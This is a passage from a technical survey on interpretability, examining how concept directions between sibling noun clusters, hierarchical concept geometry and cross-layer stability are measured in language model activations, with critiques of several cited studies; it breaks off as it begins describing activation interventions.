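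Matched sets can rule out the remaining surface properties. The researcher pairs each object occurrence with a space occurrence that has the same preceding word and a similar word length, frequency and position, and discards occurrences that have no match. "The spoon" might be paired with "the attic". If a direction fitted to these pairs still separates new pairs, the matched properties can't account for the separation.

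The strictest version matches the noun itself. It uses only words that occur in both clusters, such as "car", and takes the same number of occurrences of each word from each cluster. Any difference must then come from the preceding text, as with the clusters for "in". This may change the direction, because two uses of "car" may not differ in the same way as "spoon" and "kitchen".

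## Directions between sibling concepts in a hierarchy

If a model arranged its nouns as a tree, "spoon" and "kitchen" would share an equally strong component for physical things, and each would have another component for its own branch. The shared component would then cancel in the difference between objects and spaces. It would not fully cancel if objects were on average "more physical" than spaces, because subtraction removes only what the two clusters share equally.

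In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) looked for a tree of concepts in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B. They took 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. They used unembedding vectors, so the results don't describe activations in context or how a direction changes from layer to layer.

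### The causal inner product

This work defines a concept as a set of vocabulary entries. "Mammal" includes "dog" and "Tiger", and it is subordinate to "animal" because every mammal word is also an animal word.

Orthogonality depends on how one measures angles, and the model's output doesn't settle that. If we multiply all unembedding vectors by an invertible matrix A and all final activations by the inverse of its transpose, their dot products, the logits, stay the same, but the angles between unembedding vectors change. Park and colleagues choose A so that concepts which can vary freely of each other, such as male or female and English or French, have orthogonal vectors. They call the resulting dot product the causal inner product. In practice they estimate it by whitening the vocabulary:

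g(y) = C^(−1/2) (γ(y) − γ̄)

where γ(y) is the unembedding vector of word y, and γ̄ and C are the mean and covariance over all entries. LDA also involves a whitening step, but with the covariance within the clusters. When Park and colleagues only centred the vectors and left out the whitening, the orthogonality they had predicted did not appear.

### Why a sibling difference should be orthogonal to the parent

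Let ℓ_w be the vector for a concept w, such as "animal". Adding ℓ_w to the final activation should make animal words more likely without favouring one animal over another. The addition changes the log odds of word y₁ against word y₀ by ℓ_w·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)), so this quantity must be zero when both words are animals. All animal words, such as "cat" and "dog", therefore have the same dot product with ℓ_w. By the same argument, all other words share a common value, and a suitable choice of origin makes that value zero. Park and colleagues then fix the length of ℓ_w so that ‖ℓ_w‖² equals the animal words' dot product with ℓ_w.

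Now take a child concept z, such as "mammal". The vector ℓ_z − ℓ_w has one dot product with all mammal words, another with all other animal words, and zero with everything else. It therefore represents the contrast between mammals and other animals. Adding ℓ_w must leave that contrast alone, and under the causal inner product this makes the two vectors orthogonal:

ℓ_w·(ℓ_z − ℓ_w) = 0, and so ℓ_w·ℓ_z = ‖ℓ_w‖²

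The right-hand side doesn't mention the child. A sibling concept such as "bird" must have the same dot product with "animal", and subtracting gives

ℓ_animal·(ℓ_mammal − ℓ_bird) = 0

The result holds under even weaker assumptions for the mean difference δ between two sets of words. If every animal word has the same dot product with ℓ_animal, so do the average mammal word and the average bird word, and therefore ℓ_animal·δ = 0. This version doesn't need the whitening, because ℓ_animal acts on activations, δ is a difference of unembedding vectors, and changing A doesn't change the dot product of two such vectors.

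### An estimator with only one cluster

Real animal words don't all have the same dot product with any useful vector. Park and colleagues therefore look for the direction u that makes the concept's average projection large compared with the spread of its own words:

(u·m_w)² / (u·Σ_w u)

where m_w and Σ_w are the mean and covariance of the whitened vectors in w. The solution is proportional to Σ_w⁻¹m_w. They estimate Σ_w with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage and set the vector's length to the average projection.

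They describe this as a variant of LDA, but it uses only one cluster and compares the concept with the vocabulary average, which centring has moved to zero. Two-cluster LDA would use δ in place of m_w and pool the covariances of both clusters. Subtracting the one-cluster vectors of two siblings doesn't give the LDA direction between them. Suppose the target and sibling have means (1, 2) and (−1, 2), and both have the covariance from the earlier two-dimensional example, with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The one-cluster estimator gives about (−0.60, 1.20) for the target and (−1.46, 1.57) for the sibling. Their difference, (0.86, −0.37), is 15° away from the LDA direction, which is proportional to (1, −0.8).

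In this example the siblings share the component (0, 2). The mean difference δ = (2, 0) is orthogonal to it, but the LDA direction w is not, because it uses the second coordinate to cancel noise. If either direction is orthogonal to the parent, we should therefore expect it to be δ rather than w.

### What the vocabulary vectors show

Park and colleagues estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words and tested it on the rest. In theory, words that belong to the concept should score 1 and other words 0. Held-out members averaged close to 1 for most noun concepts, and random words averaged close to 0. When the researchers randomly shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the average for held-out members fell to about 0. The concept vectors therefore generalise to new words. Llama-3-8B gave largely the same results.

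Vectors for sibling concepts also had clearly positive cosine similarities, as expected if each contains the parent's component. These similarities almost vanished in the shuffled vocabulary. This is good evidence that related concepts share a component, but it does not show whether they share it equally.

Park and colleagues calculated how adding a parent contrast would change the log odds between words. Moving from "plant" to "animal" raised the log odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 on average, and changed those of reptile words against mammal words by an average of only −0.06. But the second change had a standard deviation of 1.2, so the odds would change by a factor of three or more for many individual word pairs. The paper points out that the calculation needs only dot products between the vectors. It restates the geometry in terms of logits and doesn't test anything that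 happens before the last layer.

The main test was whether child minus parent is orthogonal to parent, and across the WordNet concepts the cosine similarity was indeed close to zero. For plain means, this is a weaker finding than it sounds. Let a parent consist of two siblings of equal size with means m₁ and m₀. The parent's mean is (m₁ + m₀)/2, so

δ·(m₁ + m₀)/2 = (‖m₁‖² − ‖m₀‖²)/2

If two sibling clusters are equally large, their difference δ is orthogonal to the parent's mean exactly when their own means are equally long. Child minus parent is then δ/2, so testing child minus parent for orthogonality is equivalent. Any two equally large groups of words with equally long means would pass, however unrelated they are. In the Qwen cluster tree, every activation has length one, so the length of a cluster's mean depends only on how compact the cluster is. If objects and spaces were equally numerous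 and δ were orthogonal to their parent's mean, we would learn only that the two clusters are equally compact.

The controls need similarly careful interpretation. When Park and colleagues replaced the true parent with a random concept, the cosine similarity moved far from zero. This was inevitable because the random parent's vector appears on both sides of the comparison, with a minus sign on one. For two orthogonal vectors of equal length, the cosine is −0.71. When Park and colleagues shuffled the vectors but kept the true sets of words, the cosine stayed near zero. They show that set inclusion alone explains this, since the child's words are also among the words that define the parent.

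They then drew 70% of the words separately for each concept, so that a child's sample was no longer contained in its parent's. The trained vectors stayed near zero, while the shuffled ones moved to about −0.2. Sampling noise would produce roughly this shift. For random vectors and a child with half of its parent's words, the expected cosine between the plain means is −0.24. The noise affects the trained vectors less because the words of a concept share a strong component. This shared component is a real property of the model, but the held-out words had already shown it.

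*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a forum post about an earlier version of the work, goes further and calls the orthogonality a trivial consequence of whitening and high dimension. The post reports the same geometry for made-up categories of unrelated words, and even for an untrained unembedding matrix. In a model with as many dimensions as words, whitening could make practically all word vectors orthogonal. The average vector of any category would then be orthogonal to the difference between the averages of any two subsets of it. Gemma has only 2,048 dimensions for about 256,000 vocabulary entries, but random vectors in that many dimensions are still nearly orthogonal.

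The post is right about the orthogonality but not about everything else, because random categories wouldn't predict held-out words or produce similar siblings. The post also objects that "joy" and "sadness" come out orthogonal when opposites should point in opposite directions, and that this would make it impossible to steer a model both ways. This objection doesn't apply to the differences between siblings. If joy is (1, 0) and sadness is (0, 1), the difference (1, −1) leads from sadness to joy, and its negative leads back.

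### Parents and children in the middle layers

Park and colleagues leave the geometry of earlier layers open. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues studied those layers in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), using names that can span several tokens. Their data cover locations, research topics, persons, organisations and organisms, and their models are Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. They kept only cases where the model could pick the correct parent from a list.

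Their method, linear hierarchical encoding, approximates how the model gets from a child to its parent. For "Osaka", whose parent is "Japan", it works as follows:

1. Record the activation s at the last token of "Osaka" in an earlier layer (layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B), and the average activation o over the tokens of "Japan" in a later one (layer 21).
2. Approximate the computation between them as o ≈ Ws + b. The matrix W is the average, over eight training examples, of the Jacobian of the later representation with respect to the earlier one.
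3. Run the map backwards from the parent with a low-rank pseudo-inverse of W. Averaging the results over examples with the same parent and rescaling to length one gives a vector for "part of Japan" in the earlier layer.

Sakata and colleagues learn a separate map for each domain and each level of the hierarchy. They also test on branches left out of training. For locations, for instance, they train on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and test on Asia and Africa.

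To recover a child's parent, they choose the parent vector with the largest dot product with the child's activation. To test for an effect on the output, they change the child's activation h at every layer:

h ← h + β‖h‖(v_new − v_old)

where v_old and v_new are the vectors of the current and intended parents and β sets the strength. The change succeeds if the model then gives the new parent a higher probability than the old one. This is a difference between two concepts on the same level, and sometimes between true siblings. In one successful case, the predicted category for Hank Aaron changed from baseball player to soccer player, both of which come under athlete. LeBron James remained a basketball player when the target was tennis player.

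The table gives the share of parents recovered and the share of successful interventions for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Locations | Research topics | Persons | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the children's activations | 0.41 / 0.42 | 0.29 / 0.05 | 0.47 / 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.07 | 0.44 / 0.18 |
| Linear classifier (SVM) | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.36 / 0.20 | 0.63 / 0.32 | 0.72 / 0.35 | 0.55 / 0.28 |
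| Linear hierarchical encoding | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.52 / 0.35 | 0.89 / 0.65 | 0.93 / 0.57 | 0.72 / 0.57 |

The new method does best throughout, even though the classifier was trained on some of the test data, which was necessary because it can't predict parents absent from its training data. The first row is the most relevant to sibling clusters, since the difference between two such means is close to δ. The method in that row did poorly at changing the output. This may be partly because the change to the activation was small. If two means share a large component, they lie close together after rescaling to length one, so the same β moves the activation less. This result is therefore not enough to conclude that mean differences have little effect.

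The results also vary by model. On examples that all four models answered correctly, linear hierarchical encoding recovered 53% to 98% of parents, depending on model and domain. In Qwen3-14B, however, interventions succeeded in only 12% of cases for both research topics and organisms, and 25% for persons. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations that affect this model's predictions may not be linear.

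Both scores peaked when the pseudo-inverse kept roughly 150 to 250 of the models' 3,072 to 5,120 dimensions. That subspace covers all the parents at a given level of the hierarchy, so each pair of siblings could still differ along a single direction within it. Maps from one domain often recovered parents in another, but interventions using them succeeded far less often there, and almost never for some pairs of domains. A direction between two kinds of athlete may therefore tell us little about a direction between two kinds of animal.

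Sakata and colleagues nevertheless argue that the domains have similar structure. They compared the shapes of the clouds formed by the parent vectors, using a distance that doesn't require matching individual points. This distance averaged 1.88 between two hierarchical domains and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and ordinary nouns. But the parent vectors had all been passed through a low-rank map and rescaled, while the nouns were raw activations, so the processing may account for some of the gap.

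The recovered parents also do not always form a tree. Llama-3.1-8B's activations placed the Chinese city of Leping in India at one level and in Eastern Asia at the next. They also placed dolphins under cetaceans, and cetaceans under fish.

### Word co-occurrence as an explanation

A model could acquire tree-like vectors without having anything that deals with hierarchy as such. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from how often two words appear near each other in text. For words i and j they compute

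M_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / (½(P_ij + P_iP_j))

where P_ij is the probability that the two words occur together and P_i and P_j are their separate frequencies. The value is positive if the words meet more often than chance would have it. Word2vec, an older method that gives every word one vector based on its neighbours in text, produces vectors whose dot products approximate M_ij.

In Wikipedia, Nava and Wyart find that M falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words in the WordNet tree. Their fitted curve is

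f(d) = 1.967 · exp(−1.235 d)

so the dot product is about 1.97 for a word with itself, 0.57 at one step and 0.17 at two.

The orthogonality of siblings follows at once. "Bird" and "fish" are each one step from "animal", so

animal·(bird − fish) = 0.57 − 0.57 = 0

Using the average of all three words as the parent's vector also gives zero, because swapping "bird" and "fish" leaves the tree unchanged. For child minus parent, the cosine similarity with this average is −0.04, close to but not exactly zero, as in the measurements on Gemma.

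Nava and Wyart also prove, for regular trees, that the main axes of variation separate the branches from coarse to fine. In their example, one axis separates plants from animals, and weaker ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They tested this on thousands of 15-word trees. In both word2vec and Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors, the axes matched the theory much better than after shuffling the words. Co-occurrence would therefore also lead us to expect a cluster tree that splits nouns first into broad classes and then into narrower ones.

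Finally, they applied the parent–child test of Park and colleagues to vectors built from the fitted curve alone. These vectors passed about as well as Gemma's, so passing the test is no evidence that the model has a mechanism for hierarchy.

Co-occurrence is sufficient to produce the geometry in word2vec-style vectors, but nobody has shown that it causes the geometry in Gemma. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support Nava and Wyart's conclusion that the organisation may be useful for function "but is not driven by it". Training a model on text with altered co-occurrences could test whether the geometry changes accordingly. The theory also gives each word a single vector and leaves out ambiguous words, whereas activations depend on context.

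The interventions of Sakata and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. Training a model to predict text encourages it to learn and use which words occur together, so a direction can originate in co-occurrence and still affect the output. For at least three of the models, the interventions show that differences between concepts on the same level often affect the prediction, which measuring angles could not establish.

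But they don't show that the model uses a tree. If it had memorised a country for every town, replacing "part of India" with "part of Japan" could succeed just as well. Stronger evidence for a hierarchy would be if replacing Japan with France also changed the predicted continent to Europe, while replacing Japan with China left it as Asia. The success criterion compares only the old and new parents, so it can't detect either pattern. If anything, the poor transfer of interventions between domains suggests that the model learned separate associations for each domain rather than a general mechanism.

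One can test the tree's prediction for objects and spaces at layer 20 without choosing an inner product, by fitting a direction that separates physical nouns from social and abstract ones and comparing the average scores of held-out objects and spaces along it. If objects scored clearly higher, the difference between the siblings would partly be a difference in how physical the nouns are, and "objects rather than spaces" would be an incomplete name for it.

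## Comparing the direction across layers

A researcher who has fitted an LDA direction between objects and spaces at layer 20 will probably want to know whether the same distinction exists at layer 10 or layer 25. "The same" can mean four things:

1. Membership: the occurrences that form a cluster at one layer also form a cluster at the other.
2. Cosine: the vectors fitted at the two layers point in similar directions.
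3. Transfer: the direction from one layer also separates the clusters at the other.
4. Score correlation: occurrences that score high on one layer's direction also score high on the other layer's direction.

A distinction can be perfectly stable in one of these senses and not at all in another.

### How to measure each kind of stability

To test whether membership changes between layers, the researcher has to cluster again at every layer instead of keeping membership fixed. For siblings, the natural sample to recluster is their parent's members. The adjusted Rand index then compares the clusterings from two layers. It measures how often they agree on whether two occurrences belong together, corrected for chance. The index is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for unrelated ones. If two clusters are equal in size and a tenth of each moves to the other between layers, the index is 0.64.

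Computing the cosine similarity between layers requires one direction per layer, all fitted with the same method. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, the mean difference and the probe weights agreed almost perfectly at layer 1 (0.99) but much less well in the middle layers. Using the mean difference at one layer and a probe at another could therefore produce an apparent rotation of over 40° that comes entirely from the change of method.

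To test transfer, the researcher fits w at one layer and uses it to score held-out activations from another. AUROC is a better measure here than accuracy because a threshold rarely carries over between layers. Activation norms tend to grow with depth, so the scores shift and stretch even if their order stays the same. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) confirmed this growth for the Pythia family in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*. Transfer can also be asymmetric, so a vector from layer 20 may separate the clusters at layer 10 even when the one from layer 10 fails at layer 20.

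Score correlation uses a separate direction for each layer and correlates the two layers' scores across held-out occurrences. It should be computed within each cluster, because the gap between the clusters produces a correlation by itself. With two equal clusters 3.33 standard deviations apart at both layers, the correlation over all occurrences is 0.74 even if the scores within each cluster are uncorrelated.

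### When a layer acts as a linear map

Suppose that going from one layer to another multiplies every activation h by the same invertible matrix M. The difference between the means becomes Mδ and the covariance becomes MΣMᵀ. The new LDA direction is therefore

w′ = (MΣMᵀ)⁻¹Mδ = M⁻ᵀΣ⁻¹δ = M⁻ᵀw

where M⁻ᵀ is the inverse of M's transpose. The new score of an occurrence is

w′·Mh = w·M⁻¹Mh = w·h

so the scores don't change at all. (If the layer also adds a fixed vector, every score shifts by the same amount.) The mean difference and the LDA direction move in opposite ways, as Yao and colleagues' distinction between displacements and probes would lead one to expect.

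In the earlier two-dimensional example, δ was (2, 0) and w was proportional to (2, −1.6). If M keeps the first coordinate unchanged and multiplies the second by 4, δ stays at (2, 0), but w becomes (2, −0.4), which has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the old direction. The table gives all the measures for this stretch and for a 90-degree rotation of the plane.

| Measure | Before | After the stretch | After the quarter turn |
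|---|---|---|---|
| Original clusters recovered by k-means | about 75% | about 52% | about 75% |
| Cosine of old and new δ | – | 1.00 | 0 |
| Cosine of old and new w | – | 0.89 | 0 |
| Separation along the old w | 3.33 | 0.81 | −0.94 |
| Correlation of scores on the refitted directions | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After the stretch, k-means does hardly better than chance. It now splits the tokens mainly by their second coordinate, which has the largest spread but the same mean in both clusters. The old w also does badly, even though its cosine similarity with the new w is 0.89. It still subtracts 0.8 times the second coordinate from the first, but the second coordinate is now four times as large, so the subtraction adds more noise than it removes. Its separation is 0.81, well below the 2.00 that the plain mean difference achieves at either layer.

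After the quarter turn, both cosines are zero, and the old direction gives objects lower scores than spaces. But the clusters contain the same occurrences and are exactly as far apart as before. A change of coordinates like this one could produce a low cosine, so a low cosine alone doesn't show that the model has replaced one distinction with another.

Low cosines can also occur between directions that give the same scores. Add a third coordinate that is zero for every activation, and compare (2, −1.6, 0) with (2, −1.6, 2.56). Their cosine similarity is only 0.71, but every occurrence gets the same score from both. An ordinary cosine counts all dimensions equally, including those the activations hardly use. For two directions u and v at the same layer, one can instead compute

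(u·Σv) / √((u·Σu)(v·Σv))

which is the correlation of their scores within the clusters. This seems the better way to compare two filters.

Shrinkage breaks the exact invariance. In the earlier example, if λ equals τ, the average variance, at both layers, the regularised direction before the stretch is (1, −0.4) and the separation is 2.77. The stretch raises τ from 1 to 8.5, and the new direction is about (1, −0.13). Keeping the scores unchanged would require (1, −0.1). The two sets of scores still have a correlation of 0.99, but the separation rises to 3.03. In a plot over layers, the later layer would appear to distinguish the clusters better, even though it only multiplied one coordinate by four.

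Shrinking towards τI preserves the scores if the layer only rotates activations or rescales them uniformly. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before shrinking preserves the scores when the layer stretches individual coordinates, but not when it rotates the activations. A rise in separation is therefore worth rechecking with a different λ.

Real layers are not linear maps, because attention adds information from other tokens and the MLP is non-linear. The linear case is still a useful baseline, since any change that a linear map can produce may mean only that the layer recoded its input. A researcher can estimate M by regressing the later activations on the earlier ones, using documents set aside for that purpose. The vector Mᵀw′ then expresses the later direction in the earlier layer's coordinates, since w′·Mh = (Mᵀw′)·h. If w and Mᵀw′ give nearly the same scores at the earlier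 layer, a linear change of coordinates accounts for most of the apparent rotation.

### How much of the difference is noise

Sampling errors in δ are largest along the axes on which the clusters spread most, so the significance of a cosine similarity between layers depends on how that spread is distributed. If nearly all of it were evenly divided among 50 dimensions, the similarity between two meaningless mean differences would vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.14, and a similarity of 0.10 would be unremarkable. The same similarity would look highly significant if compared with those of random directions in all 3,584 dimensions, which have a standard deviation of 1/√3,584, or about 0.017.

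Using the same occurrences at both layers can also inflate the similarity between the two directions. Suppose we assign nouns to the two clusters at random, so that δ contains only noise. The residual stream carries most of each activation to the next layer, including the noise. If centred activations at layers 20 and 21 typically have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the two mean differences will also have a similarity of about 0.9. Fitting layer 20 on one half of the documents and layer 21 on the other half prevents this, because the expected similarity for random clusters is then zero.

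Noise can also make a stable direction look unstable. Split-half reliability, the cosine similarity of two directions fitted at the same layer on separate halves of the data, measures how much. Treat each fitted direction as a true direction with squared length S plus a random error with average squared length N. If the errors are independent of each other and of the true direction, the reliability is about r = S/(S + N). Between two layers with reliabilities r₁ and r₂, the errors reduce the cosine similarity by a factor of √(r₁r₂), which gives

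corrected cosine ≈ observed cosine / √(r₁r₂)

For example, suppose the observed cosine is 0.45 and the reliabilities are 0.50 and 0.52. A direction that did not change would have an observed cosine of only √(0.50 × 0.52) ≈ 0.51. The corrected cosine is 0.45/0.51 ≈ 0.88, so the apparent 63° rotation may be only 28°.

This calculation requires all three numbers to come from samples of the same size. If the 0.45 compares directions fitted on the full data, the half-sample reliabilities are too low for it. Doubling the sample halves N, which turns r into 2r/(1 + r) (the Spearman–Brown formula). The reliabilities become 0.67 and 0.68, and the corrected cosine falls to 0.67, or 48°. A corrected cosine is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also reports the sample sizes.

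The formula also fails when the errors are related. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, a September 2026 study, applied it to sentiment directions. One test compared messages written in Hausa or Yoruba with the same messages after translation into English and back. All fifteen observed cosines exceeded the formula's maximum. For Hausa in Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, the cosine was 0.889 and the supposed maximum was 0.814, so the corrected cosine would be 1.09, which is impossible. The translated messages keep the peculiarities of the originals, so the two sets share errors too. Activations of the same occurrences at two layers are probably even more closely related, which is another reason to use different documents for each layer.

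The study's main experiment shows how far reliability can vary. For each language, it used 100 pairs of messages, one pleased and one annoyed, on 25 topics. It used ten topics to choose a layer and the other fifteen to measure reliability, keeping all messages on a topic in the same half. At the final token of the English messages, in a layer chosen to suit the mean difference, Gemma 4 E2B had a reliability of 0.858 for mean differences and 0.516 for logistic probe weights. A direction that was identical in two successive layers would therefore appear to rotate by about 31° with the mean difference and 59° with the probe.

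Classification accuracy does little to reveal such noise. On Yoruba messages, the mean difference in the same model had a reliability of only 0.101, but a probe at that layer still classified 62.5% of held-out messages correctly, where chance is 50%. When the study repeated its choice of layer with twenty different divisions of the topics, the most reliable layer varied among four or five layers per model for English and between six and thirteen for Yoruba. A claim that a direction is most stable at one particular layer therefore needs to be checked across different divisions of the topics.

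A highly reliable direction may track a property other than the intended one. In AfroLlama, the study averaged the activations of all tokens in each Yoruba message. The resulting direction at layer 2 had a reliability of 0.943, but its absolute cosine similarity with a direction for sentence length was 0.997.

For LDA, the sample size gives a rough idea of how reliable the direction will be. Under the same assumptions as the earlier estimate of lost separation, the scores from two independently fitted directions have a correlation of about 1 − d/n within the clusters, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of occurrences used to fit each direction. Fitting each direction on half of the 195,000 activations for objects and spaces would give a correlation of 0.96, and using half of the 24,000 at the deepest level of the tree would give 0.70. The ordinary cosine between the directions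 may well be lower, because the errors in w are largest along axes with little variance, where they hardly affect the scores. Low reliabilities also make the correction unstable. With reliabilities of 0.10 at both layers, an observed cosine of 0.05 is corrected to 0.5, and one of 0.10 to 1.

### Axes for language, position and part of speech

In *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) studied XLM-R, a twelve-layer model trained to fill in missing words in 100 languages. They took 4,000 token activations per language at layer 8 for 88 of these languages, and used LDA to find the axes that best separate the languages. (With more than two groups, LDA returns several axes, at most one fewer than the number of groups.) They then projected activations from other layers onto the same axes.

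The projections from layers 5 to 9 were nearly identical, and those from layers 3 to 11 were still similar. The languages formed loose groups by family, such as Romance or Slavic. When Chang and colleagues fitted the axes separately at each layer, the early layers and the last one grouped languages more by script. This suggests that the middle layers leave information about language mostly unchanged, while the layers near the input and output depend more on the written form.

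This is a test of transfer, and sampling noise is unlikely to have affected it much, as there were about 350,000 activations for 768 dimensions. But Chang and colleagues present the evidence only as plots, without cosine similarities or classification scores, and a plot of whole languages would look much the same if individual tokens changed places within each language. Language is also an easy case, because every token in a text shares it and predicting words in the right language requires it at every layer, whereas the distinction between nouns that name objects and nouns that name spaces may matter only at some layers.

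Chang and colleagues did the same with axes for a token's position in the text, which were stable from the second layer almost to the last, and with axes for parts of speech, which were stable from layer 1 to layer 10. The position axes may be stable because XLM-R adds a position vector to each token before the first layer and later layers leave it there. For parts of speech, each vocabulary entry was labeled with every tag it had anywhere in an annotated corpus, so the axes may be stable because they rely on information about the words themselves that the residual stream has carried since the embedding. The same explanation would apply to objects and spaces.

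### Separability at different depths

Several studies train a new classifier at every layer and plot its accuracy. This shows which layers have a linear boundary, but not whether the boundary is the same from layer to layer. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (Kim and Lee, 2025) did this for five languages in six models, using the activation at the last token of each sentence. In one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy rose from 17.9% at layer 0, about chance, to 98.6% at layer 1. The average increase across all six models was 76.4 percentage points.

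The jump that Kim and Lee interpret as an early reorganisation of the representation may instead come from their use of the last token. If most sentences end in the same full stop or end marker, the embedding of the last token is the same in every language, so no classifier can tell the languages apart at layer 0. The first attention layer then brings in information from the rest of the sentence. A test on the words themselves might have found the languages easy to separate at layer 0, since "kitchen" and "cocina" have different embeddings.

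By the same reasoning, sibling clusters that both consist of "in" should show a similar jump, while objects and spaces probably should not. So the layer at which a distinction appears depends partly on which tokens the researcher chose.

In most of the models, language usually remained easy to recognise after layer 1. Kim and Lee report an average accuracy of 99.8% in their text, but the averages in their table range from 85.5% to 96.2%. In GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy on Chinese dropped to 59.2% by the last layer.

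Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, studied a property that takes more context to recognise, the scientific field of an abstract. They ran abstracts from six fields through eleven models and took the activation at the last token. For each of the 15 pairs of fields, they looked for a hyperplane that separates the abstracts without error. Average accuracy tended to rise towards the last layers. At layer 32 of Llama-3.1-8B, all 15 pairs were perfectly separable. The smallest GPT-2 averaged 96.7% at its last layer, with no pair perfectly separated.

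Saglam and colleagues do not describe a held-out set for this test, but overfitting alone does not explain the separability. A pair of fields had up to 40,000 abstracts, whereas a hyperplane in 4,096 dimensions can match only half of all possible labellings of 8,194 points. Separability also rises with depth. An invertible linear map cannot make inseparable groups separable, so, numerical problems aside, the later layers must have done more than apply such a map. They may have gathered more context into the last token or computed something non-linear. The test does not show whether the hyperplane at layer 32 resembles the one at layer 20.

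Computer science and electrical engineering, the pair most like siblings, were often the only two fields that a model could not separate perfectly. In the last layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral's 24B model, masking rare words at the 10% setting ended their perfect separability, while other pairs stayed highly separable up to 50 or 60%. Results for distant topics may therefore overstate how robust a direction between siblings will be.

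In the Mistral and Gemma models, accuracy rose and fell from layer to layer in a sawtooth pattern. Gemma 2 alternates between layers that attend only to nearby tokens and layers that attend to the whole text, which might explain the pattern. For Mistral, Saglam and colleagues suggest grouped-query attention, where several attention heads share keys and values, but Llama 3.1 also uses it and they report no sawtooth there. They say they have not tested either explanation. In models like these, comparing only two neighbouring layers could misrepresent the trend.

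High probe accuracy can also persist when the direction changes greatly. *Beyond Fixed Directions* compared two versions of Qwen3-0.6B, one further trained on school mathematics with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. At the same layer, the mean differences between reasoning and factual prompts in the two versions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.45, with a minimum of 0.17. Yet a probe reached an AUROC of 1.00 in both.

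Each version had new probes, so the result doesn't show that the old direction still worked. The paper also doesn't report split-half reliabilities, so it's hard to say how much of the 0.45 is due to noise. And a classifier given only how often each word occurred in the prompt had an AUROC of 0.991, so the two versions may simply have encoded the same vocabulary differences in different directions.

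### Similar activations and persistent clusters

The directions between clusters might change little across layers if the activations themselves barely changed. Lawson and colleagues measured how much activations change between layers in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using 10 million tokens. They subtracted each layer's mean activation and computed the cosine similarity between every token's activations at adjacent layers. The average similarity increased with model size.

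δ can change even when each activation is very similar to the one in the previous layer, because the means of two siblings may be no further apart than an activation moves in one layer. If all objects moved one way and all spaces another, the difference between their means could point in an entirely new direction.

Lawson and colleagues also trained a single sparse autoencoder on the activations of all layers together. Its learned directions, or latents, are the same at every layer, so one can see where each is active. They expected a latent to become active at some layer and stay active in later ones. Latents were active at several layers when measured over many tokens, but for any one token, a latent was often active at only one layer, and that layer could differ between tokens.

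The information may still be present after one layer. In the standard setting, the autoencoder keeps only the 32 strongest latents for each activation, so a latent can drop out just because others have grown stronger. A linear change of coordinates between layers could also hide a latent that is still there. To check this, Lawson and colleagues first translated the activations with the tuned lens, but latents were not clearly active at more layers. However, the tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output, so its maps may not align other properties well.

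*Part 1* examines cluster membership. It is the first in a 2026 series of posts on whether a mathematical theory of attention holds in real models. The theory treats the tokens of a prompt as points on a sphere that attract one another. In a simplified transformer whose attention matrices are all the identity, the points gather into temporary clusters and eventually collapse into a single point. *Part 1* applies HDBSCAN at each layer of several GPT-2, BERT and ALBERT models, and reports that clusters form in every model and persist across consecutive layers.

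Unlike objects and spaces, these clusters contain tokens from a single prompt of at most about 500 tokens, and a cluster could be as small as two neighbouring points. The post also had to exclude some layers from its comparisons because nearly all of their activations lie at one point. When that happens, any two layers look alike, and rounding errors determine which tokens are nearest neighbours.

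The post also measured the share of token pairs in a prompt with a cosine similarity above 0.9, in both trained models and untrained ones with random weights. In an untrained GPT-2 Large, this share levelled off at around 0.75, whereas in the trained GPT-2 Large and XL it stayed between about 0.01 and 0.16. In an untrained ALBERT, it reached 1 by about the third layer on every prompt. The post concludes that the architecture clusters tokens by default and that training reduces this clustering. Finding clusters at many successive layers is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the distinction between them.

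An untrained copy of Qwen2.5-7B would be a good control for objects and spaces. Its embeddings are random but differ between words, so word identity alone could separate new occurrences of the nouns used in the fit at several layers and make their scores correlate between layers. On nouns left out of the fit, the untrained model should do no better than chance, because its embeddings for object words have nothing in common. If the trained model separates these held-out nouns and ranks them in a similar order at layers 10, 20 and 25, word identity carried across layers cannot fully explain the result.

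## Testing whether the model uses the direction

A direction that separates new nouns at several layers may still have no influence on the model's output. To test for an influence, a researcher has to change activations along the direction and check whether the output changes as expected from the direction's label. For example, the prompt "She walked back to the kitchen" ends in a noun for a space, so "where" fits well as the next word, while "that" fits better after a noun for an object. If Qwen2.5-7B uses this distinction at layer 20, making the activation at "kitchen" more object-like should lower the logit of "where" relative to "that". It's best to choose the measure before the experiment, because almost any change to an activation alters some logits.

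### Three interventions

The most common intervention adds a vector v of length one, multiplied by a strength α:

h ← h + αv

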